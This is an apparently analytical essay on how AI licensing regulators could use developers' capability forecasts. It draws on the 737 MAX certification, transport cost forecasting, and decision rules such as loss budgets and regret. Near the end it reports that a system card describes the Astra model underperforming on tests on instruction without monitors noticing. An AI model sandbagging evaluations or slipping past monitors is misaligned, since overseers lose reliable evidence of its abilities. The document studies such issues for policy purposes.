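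The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing first planned to let MCAS move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speeds. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

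Boeing's safety assessment depended on a prediction that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognize the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. The company therefore classed such a failure in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, a major failure should happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one should happen at most about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. Letting MCAS rely on one sensor was therefore acceptable only if Boeing was right about the pilots.

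In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, examined Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react. It found that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but had not simulated the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In the real emergencies, that fault also set off several warnings, and the crews did not react as Boeing had predicted.

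Boeing had evidence that its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond might be wrong. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test, and neither did several Boeing employees who knew about it and were authorized to act for the agency.

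Key FAA certification engineers did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, although the agency's flight-test staff did, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if its technical staff had fully understood it.

Dishonesty may also have played a part. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

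Congress changed the rules in December 2020. Before the FAA can delegate findings about a critical system on an airliner, it must now check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. Manufacturers must also disclose more about such systems, and the FAA approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once for each high-nose event.

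The FAA still delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. In 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganized to reduce interference with the employees who do this work, but that managers could still retaliate against them. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX aircraft in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. An experiment in India addressed a conflict of interest similar to Boeing's by changing who chose and paid pollution auditors.

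The crashes don't show how often delegation fails, because investigators studied this aircraft only after it had crashed. In the nine years before the first crash, the FAA delegated much of its certification work, and only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline. An AI regulator with few experts might reasonably decide to delegate too.

The FAA could also have tested Boeing's prediction before approving the aircraft, by putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator that reproduced a sensor failure. A regulator deciding whether to license a training run has no equivalent test, but it can identify the assumptions that put a model in a less strict category and check them itself. If a model counts as low-risk only because the developer expects that users won't find a much better way to elicit its abilities, the regulator should examine that expectation first.

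The regulator should also reconsider a licence when a developer changes its plan. Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and some of the people certifying it never found out. A developer that adds training data or a training stage after getting its licence has also changed the system its forecast described.

### Forecasts for railways and roads

Before a government agrees to pay for a railway or a road, the project's promoters forecast what it will cost and how many people will use it. Like AI developers, they want approval and know more about their own projects than the people who can grant it. But the promoters are often public bodies, so this isn't regulation in the usual sense.

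Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared cost and traffic forecasts for transport projects with the results. Their *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002) covered 258 projects in 20 countries. On average, railways cost 45 per cent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34 per cent more, and roads 20 per cent more. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005) covered traffic on 210 projects. Railways carried only about half as many passengers as forecast, but traffic on new roads averaged 9.5 per cent above forecast.

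Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 per cent, but the errors went in both directions. A government could make rail forecasts much more accurate by halving them. No single adjustment would do the same for road forecasts, so the government would have to plan for a wide range of traffic levels.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that promoters deliberately understated costs to win approval. Honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, they reasoned, but costs had been overrunning just as badly for 70 years. Critics including Peter Love, a construction researcher, object that many overruns come from later changes to a project's design. They also dispute the measurements, because the size of an overrun depends on which early budget a researcher starts from.

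Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference class forecasting, doesn't depend on why the forecasts are wrong. It builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster collects similar past projects, calculates how far each exceeded its budget, and increases the new budget by enough to have covered the overruns on a chosen share of them. In 2004 Britain's Department for Transport published guidance based on this method. For a rail project, it recommended adding 40 per cent to the estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57 per cent for an 80 per cent chance.

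One of the first uses was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a basic cost of £255 million, or about £320 million with contingency. Applying the department's figures to the basic cost gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 per cent chance. The city later scaled back its plans for a tram network, and the single line that opened in 2014 cost more than £750 million. That line followed a different route from the proposed one, so it wasn't a direct test of the correction, but its cost shows how far a project can fall outside the usual range.

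AI regulators would have far fewer past cases to learn from. Suppose a regulator adjusts each new forecast by the largest error on record. If there are n past errors, and the next one comes from the same process, all n + 1 are equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the new error is larger than any before it, and that the adjustment is therefore too small, is:

1/(n + 1)

The 2002 study included 58 railways, so a regulator that added the largest underestimate among them to the next railway forecast would have a 1 in 59 chance of adding too little. The AI Digest survey included only four percentage scores on benchmarks, and its largest underestimate was 20 points. A regulator that added 20 points to the next forecast of this kind would have a 1 in 5 chance of adding too little. To reduce that chance to 1 in 100, it would need 99 past forecasts.

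Even these figures assume that future errors will resemble past ones. That is more plausible for railways than for AI models, because railway construction changes little from one decade to the next, while AI developers keep changing how they train their models. A regulator could start a list of forecast errors for public benchmarks, but for a threshold such as helping a novice make a pathogen, it might have no past forecasts to compare with results.

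A regulator can still follow the same order, first looking at how similar forecasts turned out and then considering the developer's reasons for thinking this model will be different. Because there are only a handful of past cases, it should start with a wide margin for error and leave the developer to justify a narrower one.

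## How can a licensing rule use a forecast and still limit the loss if it is wrong?

A regulator can decide in advance how much it is willing to lose if a forecast is wrong, then follow the forecast only as far as that limit allows. The Basel output floor similarly limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Statisticians worked out a general version of this idea in the 1950s. This approach doesn't require the regulator to determine how honest or accurate a developer is, but it often permits very little unless the regulator can undo a mistake.

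### The loss budget

One way to decide under uncertainty is to treat the forecast as correct and choose whatever does best on average. Another is the maxmin rule, which ignores the forecast and picks the decision with the best worst-case guarantee. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise. The decision-maker rules out any decision whose worst case is much worse than it needs to be, then uses the forecast to choose among the rest. In terms of payoffs, the rule is:

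choose d to maximize E[u(d, s)], subject to min<sub>s</sub> u(d, s) ≥ G − ε

- d is the decision, such as the terms of a licence.
- s is the state of the world, such as whether the model is safe or dangerous.
- u(d, s) is the payoff from decision d in state s.
- E[u(d, s)] is the average payoff from d, using the forecast's probabilities for each state.
- min<sub>s</sub> u(d, s) is the payoff from d in whichever state is worst for it.
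- G is the best worst-case guarantee that any decision offers, which is what the maxmin rule achieves.
- ε is the loss budget, or how far below G the regulator will let its worst case fall.

A decision that meets the condition is a safe policy. If the budget is zero, only maxmin decisions qualify. If the budget is larger than any possible loss, every decision qualifies, so the regulator just follows the forecast.

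Hodges and Lehmann were writing about statistics, so the following application to licensing is an illustration with invented payoffs. Suppose a regulator can grant a licence at any scale x, from 0 (refusal) to 1 (unrestricted use). If the model is safe, the public gains 10x. If it is dangerous, the public loses 40x. The developer forecasts that the model is safe with probability p, so the average payoff is:

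p × 10x − (1 − p) × 40x = (50p − 40)x

This is positive only if p is more than 0.8. A regulator that fully trusted the forecast would therefore refuse a licence at 0.79 and grant an unrestricted one at 0.81, risking a loss of 40. Under the maxmin rule, the regulator would always refuse, because refusal guarantees a payoff of 0 and any licence could lead to a loss.

If the regulator has a loss budget of 2, the worst case, −40x, must be at least −2, so x can't exceed 0.05. The regulator grants a licence at a scale of 0.05 if the forecast probability of safety is above 0.8, and otherwise refuses. A developer that raises its forecast from 0.9 to 0.999 still gets a scale of 0.05, which helps protect the regulator against inflated forecasts.

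The cap gives up most of the licence's value if the forecast is right. At a 99 per cent chance of safety, an unrestricted licence would be worth 9.5 on average, and the capped one is worth less than 0.5. Caution sacrifices less in some other problems. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) shows that when policymakers have only noisy estimates of a policy's effects, doing nothing can be the only maxmin choice. In its two toy models, however, a cautious rule often had a worst case close to that of doing nothing, and it did much better than doing nothing across most possibilities. Treating the estimates as exact did not limit the worst case in this way.

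A forecast can still have some influence when the budget is zero. In *Robust Procurement*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2025) consider a purchaser that needs approval from an authority that doesn't trust its estimates. The purchaser lists all the contracts with the best worst-case guarantee, then uses its own estimates to choose among them. A licensing regulator could do the same if several sets of conditions protected the public equally well in the worst case. In the example here, only refusal guarantees a payoff of 0, so the forecast can't affect the decision.

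Mishra and colleagues also consider a looser list, which includes any contract that achieves at least a given fraction of the best guarantee. That wouldn't help the regulator in this example, because any fraction of zero is zero. If refusal is the safest decision and its payoff is zero, the regulator has to set its budget as an absolute amount.

### Recall buys more than confidence

Suppose the developer can withdraw the model quickly enough to reduce the harm from 40x to 4x. The same budget of 2 now allows a scale of up to 0.5, ten times as large as before. The chance of safety, p, can also be lower, because the average payoff becomes (14p − 4)x, which is positive whenever p is above about 29 per cent.

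If the developer is 90 per cent confident that the model is safe and cannot recall it, the capped licence is worth 0.25 on average. Becoming certain that the model is safe would raise that value to 0.5, whereas being able to recall it would raise the value to 4.3, even with the forecast still at 90 per cent. A regulator should therefore care more about whether it can reverse a decision than about how confident the developer is.

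This result depends on the recall working, and a developer can't recall stolen or published weights. If recall failed one time in ten, the average harm from a dangerous model would be 0.9 × 4x + 0.1 × 40x, or 7.6x, and a regulator willing to use that average could allow a scale of about 0.26. If nobody knew how often recall failed, the worst case would still be 40x and the cap would return to 0.05. The regulator could improve on that by making the developer practise a recall before the licence takes effect.

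Harm also may not be proportional to scale. Someone could steal a model even if only ten employees use it. Suppose any licence exposes the public to a loss of 5 from theft, on top of the 40x. Then no licence, however small, fits within a budget of 2, though better security might help.

### A fixed reliance weight behaves differently

Giving the forecast a reliance weight of w seems to be a simpler way to limit its influence. If the forecast is above 80 per cent, it favours a scale of 1, while the maxmin scale is 0. Their weighted average is w, so the public can lose at most 40w. A loss budget of 2 therefore implies a weight of 0.05, or 0.5 if the developer can recall the model.

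The regulator could instead average the payoffs. It would give weight w to the average payoff under the forecast and the remaining weight to the worst case:

w × (50p − 40)x + (1 − w) × (−40x) = (50wp − 40)x

A licence is now worth granting only if w × p is more than 0.8. At a weight of 0.8 or less, even a 100 per cent forecast that the model is safe is not enough. At a weight of 0.85, the regulator refuses a licence if the forecast is 93 per cent and grants an unrestricted one if it is 95 per cent. The weight raises the forecast needed for a licence but doesn't limit the regulator's loss if a licensed model turns out to be unsafe.

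Hodges and Lehmann found a close relationship between weights and budgets. *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) explains that keeping the worst-case loss within a budget is equivalent to preparing for a mixture that gives part of the weight to the forecast and the rest to the most damaging alternative. But the weight that matches a given budget can change with the forecast. In the licensing example it is 0.8/p, which is 0.89 for a forecast of 90 per cent and 0.81 for a forecast of 99 per cent. At exactly that weight the regulator is indifferent between all scales, and the budget determines which one it chooses.

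A regulator with a fixed loss budget gives less weight to a forecast as the forecast becomes more reassuring, because a more reassuring forecast makes a large licence more attractive and the regulator needs more scepticism to stay within the budget. If the regulator published a single weight for forecasts in all applications, it would be setting a standard of proof. If it wants to limit losses, it should publish the budget instead.

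### Counting wrongful refusals

Under the maxmin rule, a regulator compares decisions only by their worst possible outcomes and ignores what the public loses if it refuses a safe model. According to *Starting Small* (2024), the statistician Leonard Savage criticized the rule in 1951 as too conservative. An alternative is to minimize the largest possible regret, which is the gap between what a decision yields and what the best decision would have yielded in the same circumstances. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) traces this approach to Savage and to Abraham Wald, whose work Hodges and Lehmann built on.

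In the licensing example, the best decision for a safe model is an unrestricted licence worth 10, so a licence of scale x has a regret of 10 − 10x. The best decision for a dangerous model is refusal, so the regret is 40x. A larger licence reduces regret in one state and increases it in the other, so the largest regret is smallest when the two are equal:

10 − 10x = 40x

Without any forecast, the regulator would therefore license the model at a fifth of full scale, with a regret of 8.

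*Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) derives the same result for regulators that approve new products. The right scale is the largest possible gain divided by the sum of that gain and the largest possible loss, here 10/(10 + 40). In this part of the model, the firm can claim anything without penalty, and its claims give the regulator no information. A regulator that assigns its own probabilities either approves fully or refuses. One concerned only with the worst possible product refuses unless it can rule out harm. Only a regulator that others will judge in hindsight grants partial approval, for example by limiting a product to some districts or delaying its launch.

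A regulator can use a forecast and still limit regret by setting a budget for additional regret. With a budget of 2, the largest regret can rise from 8 to 10, which permits any scale from 0 to 0.25. The regulator chooses 0.25 if the forecast chance of safety is above 80 per cent and refuses if it is below. A budget of 2 allows five times the scale it did before because it is added to the regret of 8 that the regulator already accepts. Someone who read that the budget was only 2 might not realize that the public could lose 10.

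The rules lead to very different licences:

| Rule | Scale if forecast is 70% safe | 90% safe | 99% safe | Payoff if the model is dangerous, at the largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full trust in the forecast | 0 | 1 | 1 | −40 |
| Reliance weight of 0.85, averaging payoffs | 0 | 0 | 1 | −40 |
| Loss budget of 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2 |
| Loss budget of 2, with working recall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
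| Smallest maximum regret, no forecast | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −8 |
| Regret budget of 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −10 |

*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), a survey of how economists design rules without trusting a forecast, explains why such standards lead to different choices. The maxmin choice depends on the situations where there is little to gain, while the regret choice depends on those where choosing badly loses a lot. The survey prefers a standard based on ratios, which guarantees a fixed share of the best possible result in every situation. Ratios don't suit this licensing example, because the best possible result with a dangerous model is 0.

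Regret has a more troubling defect, which *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) says researchers have recognized since Savage. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the developer also proposes a national programme that would yield 30 if the model is safe and lose 200 if it is dangerous, and the regulator must accept or reject it as a whole. The regulator would always reject it, because the possible regret is 200. But the best result with a safe model is now 30, so the regret from an ordinary licence for a safe model rises to 30 − 10x. Setting this equal to 40x, the regret if the model is dangerous, gives a scale of 0.6, three times what it was without the proposal.

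A budget based on payoffs avoids this problem, because the national programme doesn't change the guaranteed payoff of 0 from refusal. A regulator that preferred to use regret could decide in advance which alternatives count and not let applicants add any.

### Rules for untrusted predictions

Computer scientists study how a program can use a prediction that might be wrong. The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, but doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. At worst the skier pays $199, about twice the $100 it would have cost to buy skis on the first day.

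Now suppose someone predicts that the season will last at least 100 days. A skier who trusted the prediction completely would buy on the first day. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a compromise in which the skier buys after the first day but before day 100. A skier who buys on day 50 pays 149. If the prediction is right, that is about 1.5 times the minimum of 100. If the season ends that day, it is about 3 times the 50 that renting throughout would have cost.

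The first figure measures the plan's consistency, or how well it does when the prediction is right. The second measures its robustness, or how well it does no matter how wrong the prediction is. By accepting a worst case of 3 instead of 2, the skier improves the result from 2 to 1.5 when the prediction is right. This is much like a loss budget, except that it compares costs as ratios. Zhao and colleagues emphasize that the skier has to choose how far to trust the prediction before finding out how wrong it is, as a licensing regulator also would.

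*Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) covers the case in which a malicious source supplies the advice. Sometimes even a clever rule can't help much. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (2026) studies a decision-maker that sees a series of offers, must accept or reject each one immediately, and wants to do as well as someone who knew them all in advance. Without predictions, it can guarantee half of that person's result on average. If it follows the predictions half the time and ignores them otherwise, it gets at least 75 per cent when they are right and 25 per cent when an adversary chose them. Following them more or less often changes these two guarantees, but they always add up to 100 per cent, and no rule gets a higher total when predictions can take any form. A regulator facing a similar problem would gain more from better forecasts or less harmful mistakes than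 from a cleverer formula.

Some of the rules that best balance good results when a forecast is right against limited losses when it is wrong do much worse after a tiny error. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) illustrates this with a person searching for an object on a long road without knowing which way it lies. The searcher alternates directions, returning to the start after each trip and going twice as far on the next. If the object is predicted to be 1,000 metres to the east, the searcher plans the trips so that one ends exactly there. If the prediction is right, the search takes about 3,000 metres. If the object is 1,001 metres to the east, the searcher turns back one metre too soon, returns to the start, walks 2,000 metres west and back, and finds the object after about 9,000 metres in total.

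Benomar and Perchet call such a rule brittle because an error of any size can produce its worst case. In this example, that happens only when the prediction is slightly too low. They solve this by increasing the prediction by a random amount before using it. The searcher then walks somewhat farther when the prediction is right, but small errors do much less damage on average and the worst case is no worse.

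A licensing condition could be brittle in the same way. If a developer forecasts that a model will score 40 on a danger test, and the regulator requires security that is adequate only up to that score, a model that scores 41 might be as exposed as one that scores 80. Designing the security for a score of 55 would cost more but cover most small errors. Protection could still fail abruptly above 55, so the regulator might also want security that weakens gradually as capability rises. The comparison is only an analogy, because nobody in Benomar and Perchet's example has a reason to skew the prediction, while a developer might.

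That difference limits how much of this research applies to developers. Its guarantees against arbitrary predictions hold even when the forecaster is dishonest, but its guarantees of good performance after small errors are useful only if errors tend to be small. A developer that knows the licensing rule can tailor its forecast to it, which seems to be a clear case of the "endogenous error" that Zhao and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

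### Evidence that could earn a larger licence

A developer might get the cap on its licence raised by showing that its test rarely passes a dangerous model, but not by sounding more confident. Suppose the regulator licenses only models that pass a test, and the test passes at most 5 per cent of dangerous models. The average loss when the model is dangerous is then at most 0.05 × 40x, or 2x. An unrestricted licence would fit within a budget of 2 if the regulator is willing to apply the budget to average losses.

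*Certified Decisions* (2025) gives a general version of this calculation. An analyst recommends an action together with an upper limit on its loss, and the limit holds with probability 1 − α. The decision-maker compares that limit with C, the loss from a safe default. Losses run from 0 to 1. If it never follows the recommendation when the limit is above C, and otherwise follows it with probability at most u, the most it can add to its average loss is:

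u × α × (1 − C)

The added loss is at most 0.02 if the default loss is 0.2, the limit has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the decision-maker has a 50 per cent chance of following the recommendation. The decision-maker can reduce this by following recommendations less often or by requiring more reliable ones.

The error rate has to be accurate, however, and proving that takes a lot of evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that a test passes no more than 5 per cent of dangerous models, the regulator would need to see it catch 59 dangerous models out of 59. Nobody has 59 models known to be able to help a novice make a pathogen. Testers could train small models to have less dangerous abilities and to hide them, but the regulator would then have to assume that the test works equally well on frontier models.

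A low average loss also doesn't prevent a large loss in a particular case. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) points out that a guarantee about regret in economic policy applies to the method for producing recommendations, not to the particular one a policymaker receives. If a dangerous model passes the test and gets an unrestricted licence, the public loses 40. A regulator might accept a limit on only the average loss for harms that society can absorb, but it should keep a limit on the actual loss for harms such as a pandemic.

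A record of good forecasts could also justify relying on them more. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) considers a decision-maker that only partly knows how reliable a forecaster is. The decision-maker considers every set of true probabilities consistent with what it knows and prepares for the worst of them. This is the maxmin rule if it knows nothing about the forecaster's reliability, but if it knows that the forecasts are fully calibrated, it should act on them as they stand.

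In the licensing example, suppose the regulator knows only that the true chance of safety is within 10 percentage points of the developer's forecast. It should grant a licence only if the forecast is above 90 per cent, because the true figure might be 10 points lower. If the possible error is 20 points or more, no forecast can justify a licence. The regulator would still want a loss budget, in case it has underestimated the forecaster's possible error.

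Kiyani and colleagues show that forecasts need only be right on average within each group that leads to the same decision. This property, called decision calibration, is less demanding than full calibration. Suppose a regulator licenses twenty models whose forecast chances of being safe range from 81 to 99 per cent and average 90 per cent. If eighteen of them are safe, the forecasts for that group meet the standard, even if those near 81 per cent were a little too low and those near 99 per cent a little too high. The forecasts that lead to refusals must also be right on average. A regulator that knows only that the forecasts meet this standard can't expect to do better, in the worst case, by second-guessing individual forecasts.

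This standard is more realistic than full calibration, but developers still lack the scored forecasts to show that they meet it. The regulator also may never learn whether the models it refused were safe. The proof assumes that the guarantee continues to hold for new cases, which it might not if training methods change.

### Starting from the rules already in force

A loss budget can start from a regulator's existing licence conditions instead of the maxmin decision. The regulator could ask whether a forecast justifies changing those conditions, and limit the risk of doing worse than it does now. This would be easier to explain to a legislature, which may never have agreed that refusal is the right starting point.

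*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a risk assessment that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whom to release before trial. The researchers used 1,891 cases to look for better scoring rules, but the existing rules always gave the same recommendation to people with the same characteristics, so the data couldn't show what would have happened under a different one. Their method accounts for every outcome consistent with the data and changes a rule only if it can limit the probability of making things worse.

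The results depended on how much weight Ben-Michael and colleagues gave to the harm of a new violent crime. With a low weight, they could safely classify more people as lower risk, but with a high weight, the method kept the existing scoring rule. The data were too noisy to justify changing the overall bail recommendation at a reasonable level of certainty.

An AI regulator would have a similar gap in its evidence if it required the same security for every model above a given amount of training compute. It would never see how those models fare with less security, so even a good forecast might not be enough to justify relaxing the requirement. It could learn more by varying licence conditions where mistakes would do little harm, such as the number of outside testers for a model that the developer can quickly withdraw. This method also offers little protection if current safeguards are inadequate,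 because it is only meant to do no worse than they do.

### Who sets the budget?

Hodges and Lehmann left the size of the budget to whoever uses the rule. In licensing, choosing it is a political decision about how much risk the public should bear for benefits that go partly to the developer. The developer shouldn't set the budget. There is a good case for the legislature to set it, or at least limit it, before anyone applies, because a regulator that chose a new budget for each application could justify almost any decision.

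Legislators might find it easier to judge a budget by the expected gain from each increase. In the licensing example without recall, raising the budget from 2 to 3 increases the permitted scale from 0.05 to 0.075. With a forecast of 90 per cent, this adds 0.125 to the expected gain, so the public would risk losing 8 times what it expected to gain from the increase. If the developer could recall the model, the same increase would add 2.15. A legislature might reasonably refuse the increase without recall and accept it with recall.

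These comparisons require someone to measure deaths, economic benefits and scientific progress in a common unit. People will disagree about the result, and the figures of 10 and 40 affect the licence as much as the budget does. If the harm were 80x instead of 40x, a budget of 2 would allow half the scale. A developer that lost an argument about the budget could reopen it by disputing how harm is measured, so the legislature would need to set both the budget and the method of measuring harm.

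Officials may also want a different budget from the one that would serve the public. In Malladi's model, regulators care about how others will judge them. He quotes Henry Miller, a former scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, who was ready to recommend a new type of insulin after four months. His supervisor refused to approve it so soon, because people would accuse the agency of rushing if anything later went wrong. Malladi assumes that everyone eventually learns whether a product was good, even if the regulator refused it. They might learn this from another country that approved it. But if a developer never trains an AI model, people may never learn whether it would have been good. Wrongful refusals would then attract less blame than wrongful approvals, and the regulator would have a reason to act as if its budget were close to zero.

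### What if the worst case has no limit?

If a model's possible harm is unlimited, licensing it would exceed any limit on losses, so the rule would always require refusal. Some people would accept that for models that might cause human extinction. But people can imagine an unlimited disaster from almost any technology, so the regulator needs a way to decide which scenarios count.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) analyses a regulator that doesn't know how evidence about a technology's harms will emerge. Under certain conditions, limits that adapt as evidence arrives achieve the best available worst-case guarantee, while the worst case with no regulation falls short of it by an amount that grows without bound as the possible harm increases.

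A regulator can sometimes use the licence itself to make the worst case finite. It could permit a model to run only on isolated computers, restrict what the model may connect to, or forbid work on particular pathogens. The worst case would then depend on whether those barriers hold, which engineers can test more easily than they can predict what an untrained model will be able to do. If no barrier would hold against a sufficiently capable model, whether the worst case counts as finite depends on the developer's capability forecast. The loss budget then can't protect the regulator from a wrong forecast, because it is calculated on the assumption that the forecast is right.

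The regulator could instead exclude scenarios below some level of probability. Estimating those probabilities requires another forecast, about events for which nobody has a record. If the regulator does this, it should at least use the same list of scenarios for every applicant and not let applicants write the list.

### What if refusal is dangerous?

The licensing example treats refusal as perfectly safe. That would be wrong if the model were needed to find weaknesses in hospital software before criminals did, or if refusing it let a less careful developer take the applicant's place. The loss budget still works in these cases, but refusal may no longer be the safest decision.

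Suppose that denying the public a safe model causes a loss of 30, because the model could have prevented serious cyberattacks. The payoff from a safe model is then 10x − 30(1 − x), or 40x − 30, and the payoff from a dangerous one is still −40x. The worst-case loss is smallest when these are equal, at a scale of 0.375, where the regulator loses 15 either way. With a budget of 2, the regulator can choose any scale from 0.325 to 0.425. It should choose 0.425 if the forecast chance of safety is above 50 per cent and 0.325 if it is below, so even a very worrying forecast would no longer lead to refusal.

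Protecting against the worst case can have this effect in other settings. In the simplest version of Mishra and colleagues' procurement model, a purchaser worried its cost estimates might be wrong buys more from high-cost suppliers than it would if it trusted them.

Developers will have a strong incentive to claim that refusing a licence is dangerous, and that claim can affect the scale more than any capability forecast could. In the original example, the forecast could move the scale by at most 0.05, but accepting that refusal causes a loss of 30 raises even the lowest safe scale to 0.325. The regulator should therefore demand at least as much evidence about the loss from refusal as about the model. It should also check whether something less than a full licence would be enough, such as lending the model to the hospitals' security teams for three months.

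### Budgets add up

A regulator that allows a loss of 2 on each licence could lose 40 on twenty licences, as much as from one unrestricted licence for a dangerous model. If the models become dangerous for unrelated reasons, a loss of 40 is very unlikely. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is, but the average total loss is only 2. If developers all rely on the same flawed test, however, many of the models could be dangerous at once. The regulator should therefore limit the total loss and divide that limit among the licences. If the limit is 2 and there are twenty equal licences, each can have a scale of only 0.0025.

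If each application had its own budget, developers would have a reason to split their requests. A developer could apply for twenty licences for slightly different versions of one model, each at a scale of 0.05, and together they would be equivalent to an unrestricted licence. All licences for the same underlying model should therefore share one budget, whatever the developer calls them and whenever it applies.

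Budgets also add up over time. If a developer renews a licence every quarter, with a budget of 2 each time, the public could lose 8 in a year. The loss would stop at 2 if any harm came to light in the first quarter and the regulator refused to renew. So the regulator needs to know how long harm would take to become visible, which may be days for a cyberattack and much longer for the theft of a model if the thief keeps quiet.

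Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the condition as:

r(a<sub>1</sub>) + r(a<sub>2</sub>) + … + r(a<sub>t</sub>) ≥ (1 − α) × t × r(b)

The left side is the total expected reward from the actions taken in the first t periods. On the right, r(b) is the expected reward from the usual action in one period, and α is the share of the total that the company is willing to give up. Each time the company takes the usual action, it earns slightly more than the condition requires and can use the surplus later to try something riskier.

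Suppose the public gains 10 units of benefit every quarter under existing licences, and the regulator will give up at most 10 per cent of the total benefit those licences would have produced so far. After nine ordinary quarters, it can risk one quarter that yields nothing. Before risking a quarter that might lose 40 units, it would have to wait 49 quarters, or more than twelve years.

Letting unused budget build up is a poor way to handle irreversible harm. It makes sense for a company's revenue, because good months can pay for a bad one, but twelve years without a disaster don't make up for a pandemic. A regulator that saved its budget while models were weak could also take its biggest risk just as they became most dangerous. It could allow savings for losses that people can recover from, such as temporary service failures, and still limit how much the public could lose from any one model.

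## Should a developer's warning count for more than its reassurance?

A developer's warning should usually count for more than its reassurance. A developer that forecasts danger invites stricter conditions on its own product, so it has less reason to issue a false warning than a false reassurance. A regulator that acts on a false warning also tends to lose less than one that acts on a false reassurance. Both arguments have exceptions, and several came up when OpenAI warned about its GPT-6 Astra model in August 2026.

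### Statements against interest

Courts have long given more weight to statements that hurt the person making them. American federal courts normally exclude second-hand reports of what an absent witness said. They can admit such a report if the statement exposed the witness to prosecution or financial loss, so that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true.

How much more a warning should count than a reassurance depends on how often developers would warn without good reason. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, developers of dangerous models warn half the time, and developers of safe models warn 5 per cent of the time. Out of 100 models, 10 dangerous ones and 4 safe ones come with a warning, so a warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 to 71 per cent. Of the 86 models that come with a reassurance, 10 are dangerous, so a reassurance lowers the chance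 only to 12 per cent. But if warnings attracted customers and developers of safe models warned 40 per cent of the time, a warning would raise the chance to just 24 per cent.

A success on a capability test is also stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a browser has shown that it can, while a model that fails may only have lacked the right tools. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what Astra can do. It also reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform on a test, could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. Successes can mislead too, though less often. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks the model's memory of old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed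 to exploit the flaw it was given and used another that it remembered.

The argument also depends on how much harm each mistake does. In the previous section's licensing example, the public loses 10 if the regulator refuses a safe model and 40 if it fully licenses a dangerous one, so the regulator should refuse once the chance of danger exceeds 20 per cent. Delaying a safe model does much less harm than refusing it. If the model's benefits would arrive evenly over two years, a two-month delay would lose about 0.8 of the 10. If two months of testing would also settle whether the model is dangerous, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 2 per cent.

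This half of the argument fails when the public needs the model so badly that wrongly refusing a licence would do as much harm as wrongly granting one. It also fails if a temporary delay lasts so long that it amounts to a refusal.

### How the Astra warning turned out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then still in development, had Critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

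The announcement was closer to a forecast of OpenAI's own final verdict than to a strict capability forecast, because OpenAI could already test the model. It included no test scores or probability. "Cannot rule out" is consistent with a 5 or 95 per cent chance, so nobody can use it to judge OpenAI's calibration.

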